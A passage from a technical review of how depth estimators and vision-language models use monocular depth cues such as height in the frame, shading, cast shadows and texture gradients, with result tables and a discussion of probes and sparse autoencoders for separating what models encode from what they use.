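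The low score for occlusion may also understate how much models use it. The objects in the occlusion pictures all have about the same apparent size and height in the frame, and both cues suggest that the objects are equally far away. The pictures are therefore partly a conflict test, and a model that gives more weight to size and height could fail them while still using occlusion in ordinary photographs. Focus blur has a different problem, because blur alone doesn't show whether an object is nearer or farther than the point of focus.

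### Looking through glass

A pixel that shows a window has two correct distances, one to the glass and one to whatever is behind it. Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *One Scene, Two Depths*, tested which one models estimate. They marked two points in each of 3,161 photographs containing glass. In 1,378 of them, the point where the glass is nearer is also the point where the background is farther, so the order of the model's two estimates shows which surface's distance the model estimated.

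| Estimator | Followed the glass | Followed the background |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V1, large | 5% | 95% |
| Depth Anything V2, large | 65% | 35% |
| V2 tuned for indoor scenes, large | 70% | 30% |
| V2 tuned for outdoor scenes, large | 36% | 64% |
| Depth Pro | 68% | 32% |
| UniDepth-v2, large | 27% | 73% |

Two versions of Depth Anything thus behave in opposite ways, although both do well on ordinary photographs. The indoor and outdoor versions of V2 also differ, which suggests that the training data influence which surface's distance a model estimates. A laser used to collect training data may pass through a window and record the wall behind it, while graphics software can record whichever surface its programmer chooses.

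Whether a model estimates the distance to the glass or to the background behind it also depends on which details are visible. Xu and colleagues applied a filter that keeps fine detail and removes smooth areas. With filtered pictures, the large V2 model estimated the distance to the background 84% of the time, up from 35%, while V1's estimates changed much less. V2 evidently still detects the background's fine edges when it estimates the distance to the glass. The study does not test height in the frame or apparent size, but it is a good reason not to assume that a finding about one model applies to its successor.

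### Vision-language models

Across all of O3-D, the 12 VLMs scored between 47% and 56%, and Liu and colleagues conclude that none did significantly better than chance. Some models did better on individual cues. GPT-4.1 mini got 72% of the height pictures and 63% of the relative-size pictures right, and DeepSeek-VL got 62% of the latter. Most of the other cues were nearly useless even to Depth Anything V2, so they bring every model's average closer to 50%.

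Some of the failures had more to do with answer bias than with vision. VILA-1.5 mostly chose the first answer listed, and BLIP-2 almost always answered that the target was near. These models could have detected the depth cues and still scored 50%.

The VLMs were also old or small by the time the study appeared, so the results are a poor guide to current ones. The newest one tested was a July 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and most of the others were open models with only a few billion parameters.

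In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked 11 newer models which of two objects is closer. They used rendered scenes and indoor photographs. In some images, size and height both matched the true order, and in others one of the two cues was misleading. The table gives accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | Rendered: both cues right | Rendered: size misleading | Rendered: height misleading | Photographs: both cues right | Photographs: height misleading |
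|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94% | 50% | 43% | 89% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97% | 35% | 45% | 89% | 69% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 99% | 42% | 7% | 86% | 47% |
| InternVL3-38B | 98% | 39% | 24% | 88% | 63% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 33% | 47% | 87% | 53% |

All five were nearly always right in rendered scenes when the cues agreed, but did much worse when one cue was misleading. Height was the stronger cue for eight of the 11 models. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B relied on it so heavily that it got only 7% of the rendered scenes with conflicting cues right. Size misled the larger Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 models more easily than height did.

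The rendered conflicts are fairly extreme. For a nearer object to appear higher in the frame than a farther one, it usually has to be off the floor, where its height doesn't indicate its distance. Conflicts in photographs are milder, and the losses were smaller there. In the photographs that Zou and Marttinen used, the lower object was nearer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in height, while the larger object was nearer in only 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in size. Relying more on height would therefore help a model trained on similar pictures, though these figures don't prove that it learned the preference this way.

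More capable models show the effect too. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on benchmark photographs. Their accuracy was 10 to 22 points lower when the object lower in the image was farther away. All of these tests measure a model's answers, but its activations may encode the correct order even when its answer is wrong.

Dan also asked about relations other than depth order. In one rendered scene, the models had to judge whether a cube would fit between two other objects. The cube was 132 pixels wide in the picture and the gap only 60, but the cube was much nearer the camera. In the scene itself, the cube was 1.12 units wide and the gap 1.85. All three models said it would not fit. When they saw a map of the same scene from above, all three said it would, so they understood the question but had not corrected the widths for distance.

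### Common mistakes in testing

Pasted objects can look wrong in ways that affect the distance estimate. If van Dijk and de Croon had tested size by pasting in fridges without shadows, MonoDepth would have missed the fridges, and they would have learned nothing about how it uses size. A good control is a set of pictures in which the object shrinks and moves with distance as it would in reality. If the model fails on these pictures, its failures on the other test pictures are hard to interpret.

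Even a well-made picture with conflicting cues can have more than one sensible interpretation. A small car standing close to the camera might be a toy, and a model that judges its distance by where it touches the ground would then be right. MonoDepth's result therefore doesn't rule out that it could use size if the ground were hidden.

An experimenter can also easily change two cues at once by mistake. For example, shrinking the 54-pixel car to half its size around its centre raises the bottom of the car by 13.5 pixels, so the height formula gives 25.9 metres instead of 20. A model that ignores size could therefore increase its estimate by almost 6 metres. Keeping the point where the tyres meet the road in the same place avoids this.

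Ordinary photographs also often contain several depth cues at once. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 random images from DepthCues, the benchmark by Danier and colleagues, and found that occlusion, height in the frame, relative size and linear perspective each appeared in 60–80% of them. A model could therefore do well on a task named after one of these cues by using another.

Explanations for a model's errors also need testing. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) built an automatic audit that finds regions where a depth estimator is badly wrong and labels each with a likely cause, such as a reflection, a thin object or a textureless surface. They applied it to eight estimators, including Depth Anything V2 and Depth Pro.

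The labels often sounded convincing but did poorly in tests. Without seeing the labels, five people judged the causes of 300 errors made by Depth Anything V2 Small. Agreement between the labels and the people's consensus was 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The people's agreement with one another was also low, at 0.32, so their consensus is uncertain. The reflection label seemed to work on photographs but failed on rendered scenes, because it mostly detected places where the depth sensor returned no reading, and rendered scenes have no such places.

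Ali and colleagues also edited the pictures to remove the supposed causes of errors. Only one of the four edits reduced errors more in the labelled regions than in similar regions without the label. That edit enlarged the picture to reduce errors at object boundaries. Retraining with extra weight on the boundary regions increased boundary errors on new pictures. A more direct edit gave clearer evidence about reflections. When the researchers removed shiny highlights from rendered scenes, errors fell more in regions that had contained more highlights.

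### Accuracy and human judgement

A model can estimate distance accurately without using the same cues as people. MonoDepth works well on ordinary KITTI pictures while ignoring the size of cars, whereas people use both size and vertical position, according to the research that van Dijk and de Croon review. In one experiment, the apparent size of cubes affected people's distance estimates even though they did not know the cubes' true size and could see other cues. In another, a background that looked like a ceiling reversed the effect of vertical position, so lower objects looked farther away.

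Kubota and Fukiage (2026), in *Benchmarking Human and DNN Biases in Monocular Depth Estimation*, compared human errors in judging distance with those of 69 networks. Participants estimated the distances to four marked points in each photograph, which showed either an indoor scene from NYU or a street scene from KITTI. The researchers measured how closely each network's errors matched those of the participants, after accounting for the true distances.

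More accurate networks made more human-like errors, but only up to roughly human accuracy. Beyond that point, the similarity declined, much more steeply on KITTI. Kubota and Fukiage suggest that the best networks may use cues specific to a dataset. A rule that works only for a camera at a fixed height would be one example.

The comparison doesn't identify which cues the networks used, though. Part of the decline could also come from noise in the measured distances. As a network's errors shrink, this noise makes up more of the remaining error, and there is no reason to expect it to match human errors.

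Similar errors do not prove similar cues either. Dan had VLMs draw overhead maps of rendered scenes and scored how much each map corrected for the way a picture compresses depth. A score of 0 means the map copies the picture's layout, and 1 means it matches the real scene. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 0.6, close to the partial correction that earlier studies found in people, while GPT-5.5 scored between about 0 and 0.12. Opus 5.5 could have reached its score by using height in the frame, apparent size or both. To find out which, someone would have to change one of those cues in the scenes and see whether the maps change.

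## Brightness, shading and texture gradients as cues to surface shape

Shading and texture gradients are the main cues in a single image to surface shape, such as whether a round patch on a wall is a bump or a dent. Height in the frame and apparent size can show how far away an object is, but not this kind of shape.

### A bump and a dent

For a matte surface under light from one direction, shading follows a simple formula:

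Brightness = reflectance × cosine of the angle between surface and light

A surface's brightness depends on its reflectance, which is the fraction of light it sends back, and on the angle between the direction it faces and the direction of the light. The surface is brightest where it faces the light head-on.

In this example, a camera views a bump on a wall straight on. The wall has a reflectance of 0.8, and the light comes from 40° above the line of sight. The bump's upper side faces 30° upwards, which is 10° from the direction of the light, and its lower side faces 30° downwards, which is 70° from it. In a dent, the upper side faces down and the lower side faces up. The table compares this bump with a dent lit from 40° below the line of sight.

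| Part | Bump lit from above: angle to light | Dent lit from below: angle to light | Brightness of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper side | 10° | 10° | 0.79 |
| Centre | 40° | 40° | 0.61 |
| Lower side | 70° | 70° | 0.27 |

The two images are identical, so a model can't tell the bump from the dent by shading alone. It needs some assumption about where the light comes from or which shapes are common.

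Reflectance adds another ambiguity, because the centre would look the same if it were a darker patch, with a reflectance of 0.61, facing the light directly. A flat wall painted in the right shades of grey could reproduce the whole image. Depth is uncertain too, because a shallower bump under different light can look like a deeper one. Han, Zickler and Nishino (2024) review these ambiguities in *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion* and note that many disappear when an image also contains glossy highlights, cast shadows or a repeated texture.

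Networks can learn to separate lighting from reflectance to some extent. Patel, Flachot and colleagues (2024), in *Lightness Illusions Through AI Eyes*, trained several networks to estimate reflectance in rendered scenes, then tested them on pictures that make people misjudge how light a surface is. The networks made similar mistakes on most of the pictures, and their estimates depended strongly on pixels in shadowed regions. But their training task required them to account for lighting, and a depth estimator may be able to do well without doing so.

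### Which way the training light came from

Han and colleagues tested whether the lighting in the training images affects how a model interprets an ambiguous picture. Their model estimates which way each point on a surface faces. It starts from random noise, so it can produce different shapes from the same picture.

Two versions of the model were trained on renderings of the same everyday objects. In the first version's training images, the light directions were spread evenly within 60° of the viewing direction. In the second version's, 80% of the images had light from above. Each version then generated 50 shapes for a single test picture, which could show either a dent lit from above or a bump lit from below. The first version produced a balanced mix of bumps and dents, while the second produced dents more often.

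Because the shapes were the same, this is good evidence that lighting in the training images can influence the choice. The size of the effect is unknown because Han and colleagues show the 50 samples as a plot with a few example shapes and give no counts. They also compared only one model of each kind on one picture, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the result.

The mix of shapes in the training images matters as well. Suppose that 80% of images have light from above and that bumps and dents are equally common. Among pictures that are bright at the bottom, as the test picture was, 80% then show dents. If 90% of the shapes are bumps, the calculation changes:

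Dents lit from above: 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of all images

Bumps lit from below: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all images

Now 69% of the pictures that are bright at the bottom show bumps (18 out of 26), so a model that follows these frequencies should answer "bump" for such a picture, even though most of its training pictures were lit from above.

Everyday objects mostly bulge outwards, and convex shapes dominated the patches Han and colleagues used for training. When they added copies of the patches with the bumps and dents reversed, the model's outputs for ambiguous pictures became more varied.

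When tested on a few ambiguous pictures, Marigold and Wonder3D, which both build on the image generator Stable Diffusion, tended to estimate the shape that fits light from above. For a picture of rounded bumps lit from below, both estimated hollows. The first version of Depth Anything correctly estimated bumps, but a model that treats every ambiguous patch as a bump would have produced the same result.

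### Darker points tend to be farther away

Under an overcast sky, light arrives from all directions and the cosine formula no longer applies. A point's brightness then depends on how much of the sky it is exposed to, so the bottom of a crevice looks darker than the surface around it. Hibbard, Goutcher and colleagues call this relationship "dark-is-deep" in *Luminance contrast provides metric depth information* (2023).

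The relationship also appears in natural scenes. In *Perceived Depth in Natural Images Reflects Encoding of Low-Level Luminance Statistics* (2014), Cooper and Norcia found a link between relative luminance (measured brightness) and depth that a visual system could use. When they exaggerated the link in pictures, people saw more depth. In a follow-up, *Predicting Cortical Dark/Bright Asymmetries from Natural Image Statistics and Early Visual Transforms* (2015), they analysed 31 scenes with distances from a laser scanner. Dark points tended to be farther away than the average distance of their surroundings.

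The link between brightness and distance seems to be weak. For comparison with the real scenes, Cooper and Norcia made artificial images in which the two had a correlation of −0.07. At that strength, brightness accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in distance (0.07 squared). Brightness could still be more useful in particular places, such as folds in cloth.

The link also holds only locally. In the scenes that Hibbard and colleagues built from scans of real objects, farther objects were slightly brighter on average, because objects differ in reflectance. The team edited these scenes in two ways and asked 15 people to judge the distance between two marked points.

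The first edit made the far points on each object slightly darker and the near points slightly lighter, by less than 10%. People viewing the scene with one eye judged the points to be farther apart than when the far points were lightened and the near points darkened. The second edit darkened or lightened whole objects according to their distance. It had no significant effect, perhaps because people took a darker object to be made of darker material.

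Both edits would suit a depth estimator, because they leave every outline and position in place.

### Evidence from depth networks

There is little direct evidence that depth networks use shading. Van Dijk and de Croon left it out of their main tests of MonoDepth because they considered it less relevant to the distance of obstacles. In Liu and colleagues' rendered scenes, the smallest Depth Anything V2 model did no better than guessing when light and shadow were the only cues. Neither study tested whether a network uses shading to judge the shape of a surface.

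Wu, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Machine Perceive Depth for Indoor Single Images with CNN?*, came closer by training separate networks on different parts of the information in NYU's indoor photographs. The results below come from an earlier version, *Depth Insight* (2023). Accuracy is the share of pixels whose estimated depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

| What the network received | Accuracy |
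|---|---|
| Original colour picture | 98.1% |
| Edges only | 96.5% |
| Shuffled patches | 50.0% |
| Scrambled colour picture | 43.5% |
| Scrambled saturation | 36.9% |
| Scrambled greyscale picture | 36.1% |

The scrambling treats a picture as a sum of waves and shifts each wave by a random amount. This keeps the overall balance of coarse and fine variation but makes the objects unrecognisable. Wu and colleagues scrambled the depth maps as well.

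The edge map discards smooth shading, so a network can evidently do well on these rooms without it. Edges still show perspective, occlusion, apparent size and height in the frame. We can learn almost nothing about shading from the low score for scrambled greyscale, because shading depends on where a surface gets brighter or darker, and scrambling destroys that information.

Like Mütze's results, these scores measure what a network can learn from each cue, not what it normally uses. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues therefore changed the contrast and saturation of test pictures for an already trained network. Its performance changed very little when they multiplied the contrast by between 0.6 and 1.6, and changes in saturation also had a weak effect. Larger changes in contrast reduced performance sharply, but they also erased detail by turning parts of the picture solid black or white.

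Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate contrast from shading and shape. A moderate contrast change leaves the bright side of a cushion brighter than its dark side, so a network that relies on shading could still give much the same answer. To test whether a network relies on shading, someone would have to move the light without changing the cushion.

### Shading in object recognition

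Shading can also help a model name an object, especially when the outline is uninformative. A mug seen from directly above has a round outline, but shading can reveal the hollow inside it.

Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, made 120,000 renderings of objects in which they replaced the normal surface texture with another. Some had shading and attached shadows (the dark areas on the side facing away from the light). Others had neither, so only the outer contour showed the shape.

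People were much better than any of the networks at naming the objects by shape. The difference was smaller when the images included shading, and Cutler and colleagues conclude that shading cues reduce the networks' bias towards texture. This is another reason to be careful with shape-bias scores from flat or heavily stylised images, which may leave out shape information that networks can use.

Shading helped people mainly when they saw an object from an unusual angle, while it helped the networks most on ordinary views. Cutler and colleagues argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks use it as another surface pattern, much like texture.

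That is possible, but the pattern of gains could have simpler causes. People may already recognise most objects from ordinary angles by their outline, leaving little room for improvement. Networks may do so badly on unusual views, which are rare in many training sets, that an extra cue is not enough to produce the right answer. Comparing views on which people and networks start with the same accuracy would help rule out these explanations. Another test would be to put the shading of one object inside the outline of another. If a network uses shading only as a surface pattern, the mismatch should have little effect on its accuracy.

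### Slant from texture gradients

A round dot on a surface looks narrower as the surface turns away from the camera. At a slant of 60°, it looks about half as wide as it is tall, because the cosine of 60° is 0.5. The narrowing shows how strongly the surface slants, but not which side is nearer. Changes in dot size across the surface can show that.

For example, an open book might have polka-dot pages, each slanted at 45°, with the outer edges nearer to the camera than the spine. If the book fills a 60° field of view, dots at the outer edges look 58% taller than those at the spine. If the camera moves back until the book fills only 5°, the difference falls to 4%. The direction of the fold is then hard to see, even in an enlarged picture.

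In *On Human-like Biases in Convolutional Neural Networks for the Perception of Slant from Texture*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rendered 2,000 folded surfaces with random dots and no shading. They trained networks to compress each picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild the picture from it, without giving the networks any information about slant. They then fitted simple classifiers to those numbers.

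These classifiers misjudged the direction of the fold more often when the field of view was small. Measures of slant based on them were higher for wide views, folds that pointed towards the camera and regular dot patterns. Earlier experiments had found the same biases in people. Networks trained on the correct slant, or only on the direction of the fold, did not show these biases.

The mistakes at small fields of view are not surprising, since a 4% difference in size is hard for any system to detect. The other biases are more interesting, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues do not claim that people and networks share a mechanism. The experiment shows that convolutional networks can estimate slant from texture when the images contain no other cue, but not that a depth estimator does so in photographs, where the edges of a floor or wall often reveal its slant as well.

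### Cast shadows

A cast shadow can reveal where the light comes from, which can help determine whether a patch is a bump or a dent. Morita, Kitada and colleagues (*Where Did the Light Come From?*, 2026) used 458 scenes built from real photographs to test how well VLMs understand shadow direction.

The researchers set three tasks. In the first, a model had to say whether a visible shadow fell left, right or downwards in the picture. In the second, they removed the object's shadow and asked where it should fall, so the model had to use other evidence, such as nearby shadows. In the third, the model saw two versions of a scene and had to choose the physically correct one. To make the wrong version, they mirrored the object and its shadow but left the background unchanged.

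The table shows results for five of the 21 models. The scores give each possible answer equal weight, so a model that always chose "right" in the first two tasks would score 33%.

| | Visible shadow | Removed shadow | Correct or mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| People | 93% | 86% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 51% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 46% | 54% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87% | 44% | 52% |
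| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76% | 38% | 55% |
| InternVL3-38B | 58% | 34% | 51% |

The better models could usually describe a visible shadow, but had great difficulty working out where a missing one should fall. Only three people provided the human scores, each answering for 80 scenes per task, but their scores show that the scenes contain enough evidence to do the tasks.

Many models gave nearly the same answer every time. With the shadow removed, Gemma-4-26B answered "right" for 84% of the scenes. In the third task, 11 of the 19 open models chose the same side at least 90% of the time. Morita and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so a model that nearly always chooses the same side scores near 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct in both orders for 45.5% of pairs, against 25% for random guessing, so it was using the pictures to some extent.

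The models did detect whether a shadow was present. When choosing between a correct shadow and no shadow, the open models averaged 80%. Morita and colleagues point out that the models might have chosen the shadow because the other picture looked incomplete, without relating the shadow to the light.

Asking the models to reason step by step did not improve accuracy, but having an image editor draw the missing shadow did. Each open model prompted the editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, to add the shadow but did not specify its direction. The model then described the direction of the shadow in the edited image. Average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 58.9%. When the researchers supplied shadows in random directions instead, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, so the improvement came from the direction of the shadows the editor drew.

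Morita and colleagues suggest that image generators learn about light because they have to reproduce it, whereas a VLM can often produce the right text without learning about light. This is plausible, but the editor and the VLMs differ in much more than their training task. The VLMs' activations could also encode the light's direction even though their answers do not reflect it. Probes have found information about shadows in encoders such as DINOv2.

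### A controlled test for shading

To test whether a depth estimator uses shading, an experimenter can render a bump on a plain matte wall with no visible outline or cast shadows. The experimenter can first move the light from above to below, which changes the brightness but not the shape. The resulting depth estimates should differ depending on the strategy the estimator uses.

| What the model does | Bump lit from above | Same bump lit from below |
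|---|---|---|
| Uses shading and assumes light from above | Estimates a bump | Estimates a dent |
| Treats darker points as farther | Puts the lower side farther away | Puts the upper side farther away |
| Treats every ambiguous patch as a bump | Estimates a bump | Estimates a bump |
| Ignores shading | Gives some fixed estimate | Gives the same estimate |

If the estimate stays the same, this part of the test can't distinguish between the last two strategies. Removing the shading, so that the wall is evenly grey, can help. A model that uses shading only to detect that something is there should then stop estimating a bump. As a control, the experimenter can also darken every part of the picture by the same proportion, which should not affect the estimated shape.

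The second step is to change the shape while keeping the average brightness constant. Replacing the bump with a dent under the same light does this automatically, because the brightness values from the earlier example (0.79, 0.61 and 0.27) appear in reverse order. Other changes require adjusting the brightness. Reducing the slope of the sides from 30° to 20° raises the average of the three values from 0.56 to 0.59, so the experimenter has to darken the picture by about 5%.

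The image also needs to show where the light comes from, or there is no right answer. A ball beside the patch would show this, because its outline identifies it as a ball and its bright side faces the light. Without the ball, the test measures which interpretation the model prefers rather than whether it can use shading correctly.

A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below should produce the same image, so comparing the two images is a simple way to check the rendering. If they differ, something other than shading is affecting them, such as a cast shadow or rendering noise that varies with the lighting.

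Moving the light tests reliance on shading better than turning the photograph upside down, which also reverses height in the frame. An estimator that relies on height could change its answer to the inverted photograph even if it ignored shading completely.

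## Telling what a model encodes from what it uses

Most of the tests so far measure a model's answers, so they can miss information that is in the activations but doesn't affect the answer. Researchers look for this information with probes and with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler parts. To find out whether an answer depends on the information, they have to change the activations or the image and see whether the answer changes.

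A model can encode much more information than it uses. On one set of rendered scenes, Zou and Marttinen recovered the correct depth order from a vision-language model's activations 99% of the time, while the model answered correctly only 43% of the time.

### How a probe works

Training a probe leaves the model itself unchanged. To find out whether activations encode which of two objects is nearer, Zou and Marttinen start with the list of numbers that the model computes for each image patch. They average these lists over the patches covering object A, do the same for object B, and subtract the second average from the first. A logistic probe then converts the list of differences, d, into a probability:

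P(A is nearer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·d + b))

The vector w contains a weight for each number in d, and w·d is the weighted sum of the differences. The constant b shifts the result towards one answer. Training adjusts w and b to give the known right answers high probabilities, with a small penalty for large weights.

Suppose d is (2, −1), w is (0.5, −1) and b is 0. w·d is 1 + 1 = 2, so the probability that A is nearer is 0.88. Swapping the objects reverses the signs in d and lowers the probability to 0.12.

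### Controls for a probe

A probe with many weights can fit its training examples by chance, so its score should come from new images. In *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) fitted a separate linear regression within each of 100 indoor photographs, predicting each patch's depth from its 1,024 DINOv3 activations. They mention no test on held-out patches. If the photographs were 640 by 480 pixels, each had 1,200 patches, and a regression with 1,024 weights would explain about 85% of the variation even if the activations were random. Deeper layers gave better predictions, which may be a real trend, but the fit is weak evidence of how much depth information any one layer encodes.

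A probe can also score well by using a different property that correlates with the right answer. In Zou and Marttinen's photographs, when one object was clearly lower in the frame than another, it was usually nearer, so a probe trained on such pairs could score about 76% from vertical position alone. Zou and Marttinen therefore trained their probes on pairs in which the nearer object was larger as often as smaller, and higher as often as lower.

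The probe could also predict which object is nearer from the objects' categories, because a cup, for example, is often nearer than a sofa. On photographs, the probe for Qwen3-VL-8B was right for 84.4% of pairs whose combination of categories was absent from the probe's training set, almost the same as the 84.5% for all pairs.

Zou and Marttinen also replaced the picture with plain grey while keeping the question, the probe and the patch positions. On photographs in which height was misleading, the readout's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3%, so the readout depended on the picture. Accuracy below the roughly 50% expected from guessing suggests that the patch positions still had some influence, because the lower object was the wrong answer in every one of these photographs. The readout was mostly right on the original pictures despite that influence.

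The type of probe also affects the score. Danier and colleagues found that a linear probe barely did better than guessing at matching shadows to objects, while a small two-layer network did much better. This may be because they subtracted one set of activations from the other. A match should give a difference near zero, and a linear probe can't easily separate values near zero from large positive or negative ones. But a more flexible probe can also learn more of the task itself, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model encodes. For comparison, they trained whole networks from scratch on the same tasks.

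### DepthCues

The DepthCues benchmark applies probes to 20 pretrained models, with one task for each of six cues. The task for height in the frame is to locate the horizon, and the task for perspective is to locate the point where parallel lines converge. The other tasks are to match a shadow to an object and to decide whether something partly hides an object, which of two objects is larger in real life, and which of two regions on a textured plane is nearer.

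Danier and colleagues tried four layers of each model where possible, chose the layer that did best on separate validation images, and trained the probe five times. The table shows average accuracy for seven models. For height and perspective, an answer counts as correct if it is close enough to the true horizon or convergence point. The other tasks have two possible answers.

| Model | Height in the frame | Light and shadow | Occlusion | Perspective | Size | Texture gradient |
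|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 84% | 85% | 81% | 97% | 84% | 90% |
| DINOv2 | 79% | 84% | 80% | 95% | 84% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 69% | 79% | 78% | 93% | 78% | 84% |
| SigLIP (image-text model) | 71% | 77% | 78% | 90% | 81% | 76% |
| CroCo (trained on pairs of views) | 57% | 78% | 69% | 75% | 76% | 92% |
| ResNet-50 | 58% | 61% | 76% | 53% | 76% | 68% |
| CLIP | 28% | 62% | 58% | 58% | 68% | 67% |

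Depth Anything V2 had the highest average, but DINOv2 was close behind on most cues although it was not trained to estimate depth. CroCo was the best of all 20 models on texture gradients. It learns to reconstruct hidden parts of one view of a scene using another view, which probably rewards representing fine surface detail.

CLIP's low scores may be due more to the choice of activations than to what CLIP encodes. Danier and colleagues probed only the activations for image patches and left out the summary token. With the same restriction, a linear probe on CLIP classified only 0.59% of ImageNet pictures correctly, although CLIP is good at recognising objects. Some of its depth information may also be in the summary token.

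Models trained on more images tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69. The correlation excludes CLIP, SigLIP and Stable Diffusion, which also learned from text. The remaining models also differ in architecture, training method and type of image, so the correlation doesn't show that more images would improve any particular model. DINO, an earlier self-supervised model, outscored many models trained on far more images.

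A more basic problem, which Liu and colleagues found, is that the photographs often contain several cues at once. A probe might locate the horizon from converging lines, for example, or decide that a van is larger than a car by recognising the two vehicles. Only the texture-gradient pictures were rendered to contain a single cue. High scores on the other tasks are good evidence that the activations encode the answers, but not that they encode the cue each task is named after.

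The scores also can't show that a depth estimator uses these cues. Models that did well on DepthCues tended to estimate depth well, but better activations in general could explain both. Danier and colleagues tested the link by training DINOv2 further on the six tasks. Depth accuracy on indoor photographs fell from 87.8% to 87.1% when they used only the new activations, and rose to 88.5% when they combined them with the old ones. Adding random numbers instead of the new activations didn't help, so the very small gain came from the extra training.

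### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that someone has chosen to test. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of properties in advance, because it rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained one on DINOv2's activations for 1.4 million ImageNet pictures. DINOv2 computes 768 numbers for each image patch, and the dictionary has 32,000 features, each of which is also a list of 768 numbers. An encoder gives every feature a strength, and a selection step keeps about eight of the strengths per patch and sets the rest to zero. The sum of the remaining features, each multiplied by its strength, should come close to the original activations. For a patch of pavement, the result might be:

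Activations ≈ 2.1 × feature 310 + 0.8 × feature 4,722 + …

Training adjusts both the encoder and the dictionary to make the sums more accurate. People then look at the images in which a feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "converging lines". In this case, the sums accounted for more than 88% of the variation in the activations, and the remainder could also contain cues.

### Depth features in DINOv2

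DINOv2 doesn't output depth, so Fel and colleagues added a linear layer that predicts it from DINOv2's activations. They ranked features by their average strength and their effect on the layer's prediction, then examined the top 100.

To sort these features, they altered the pictures in five ways and recorded how much each feature's strength changed. They blurred whole pictures, applied a local median filter to suppress shadows, kept only fine detail, enhanced soft edges, and warped the geometry. Three groups emerged:

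- Perspective features responded to warping and to the filter that keeps fine detail. They were active along converging lines.
- Shadow features responded mainly to the median filter. They were active on cast shadows and gradual changes in lighting.
- Features for changes in spatial detail responded to both the blur and the median filter. They were active where sharp or highly textured areas met smoother ones.

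Many features responded to several of the alterations and did not fit neatly into one group.

The groups depend on how selective the alterations are. A median filter suppresses small shadows, but Burgert and colleagues tested the same type of filter as a way to remove texture and found that it also damaged edges. A feature that weakens after median filtering could therefore be responding to fine texture rather than shadows. Fel and colleagues also looked at the pictures that activated each feature, which makes the shadow label more plausible, but moving a lamp in a rendered room would test it more directly.

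In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) compared DINOv2 with SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and found depth features that were active almost only in DINOv2. They trained a single dictionary for all three models, so a feature found in one model's activations also had to help reconstruct those of the other two. They then counted how often each feature was active in each model. Most features were active in at least two models, but the few that were active almost only in DINOv2 included features for lines running towards a vanishing point, groups of objects at different depths, and ground sloping uphill.

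Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 learned such features because it was trained by comparing different crops of the same picture and predicting hidden patches. This explanation is reasonable, but the only evidence for the features' labels is example pictures.

The result also doesn't show that SigLIP lacks information about perspective. Using SigLIP's activations, Danier and colleagues' probe located the vanishing point in 90% of pictures, compared with 95% using DINOv2's. SigLIP may spread this information over many features, or encode it in layers before the final one, which Thasarathan and colleagues examined.

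### What a feature's label leaves open

Like a heatmap, a map of where a feature is active may not show what causes the activity, so it can suggest the wrong label. For several animal classes, Fel and colleagues found features that were active everywhere except on the animal. When they masked parts of a rabbit picture, hiding the rabbit reduced such a feature's activity most, though someone who saw only the map might have labeled the feature "grass" or "background".

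A feature's label can also fit thousands of photographs and still be wrong. If striped birds in a collection usually sit on branches, a feature that responds to branches will match the label "striped". Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested labels with pairs of bird pictures that differed in only one attribute. They made the pairs with an image editor, for instance by turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and removed failed edits by hand.

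For each attribute, the researchers first found the features that best matched people's annotations of ordinary photographs. They then checked whether these features switched on when an edit added the attribute and off when an edit removed it. With one common type of autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but beyond a fairly small size, their features responded much less reliably to the edits. Part of the better match is due to chance, since even an untrained autoencoder matched more annotations as its dictionary grew.

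Klotz and colleagues' dictionaries had at most 4,096 features, and not all the other types of autoencoder showed the same decline, so we can't judge from this result how reliable Fel and colleagues' 32,000 features are. It does show that a good match with annotations is not enough. The equivalent test for a shadow feature would compare two pictures that are identical except for one cast shadow.

Features can also divide a property in ways people would not. One feature might respond to stripes and another to bellies, with no single feature for a striped belly. A general shadow feature might not respond to shadows under cars because a more specialised feature covers them. In Klotz and colleagues' tests, even the best groups of features were much worse than a linear probe on the original activations at identifying the annotated attributes. Failing to find a feature for a cue is therefore weak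 evidence that the model doesn't encode it.

None of these tests shows that a model uses a feature. The depth layer that Fel and colleagues added does use the features they ranked, but they trained that layer themselves.

### Correct depth order behind wrong answers

Zou and Marttinen's study is the most complete test of the difference between encoding and use, because it compares a model's answers with its activations on the same pictures and then changes the activations. It uses 500 rendered scenes per condition, each showing two simple shapes in a room with a chequered floor.

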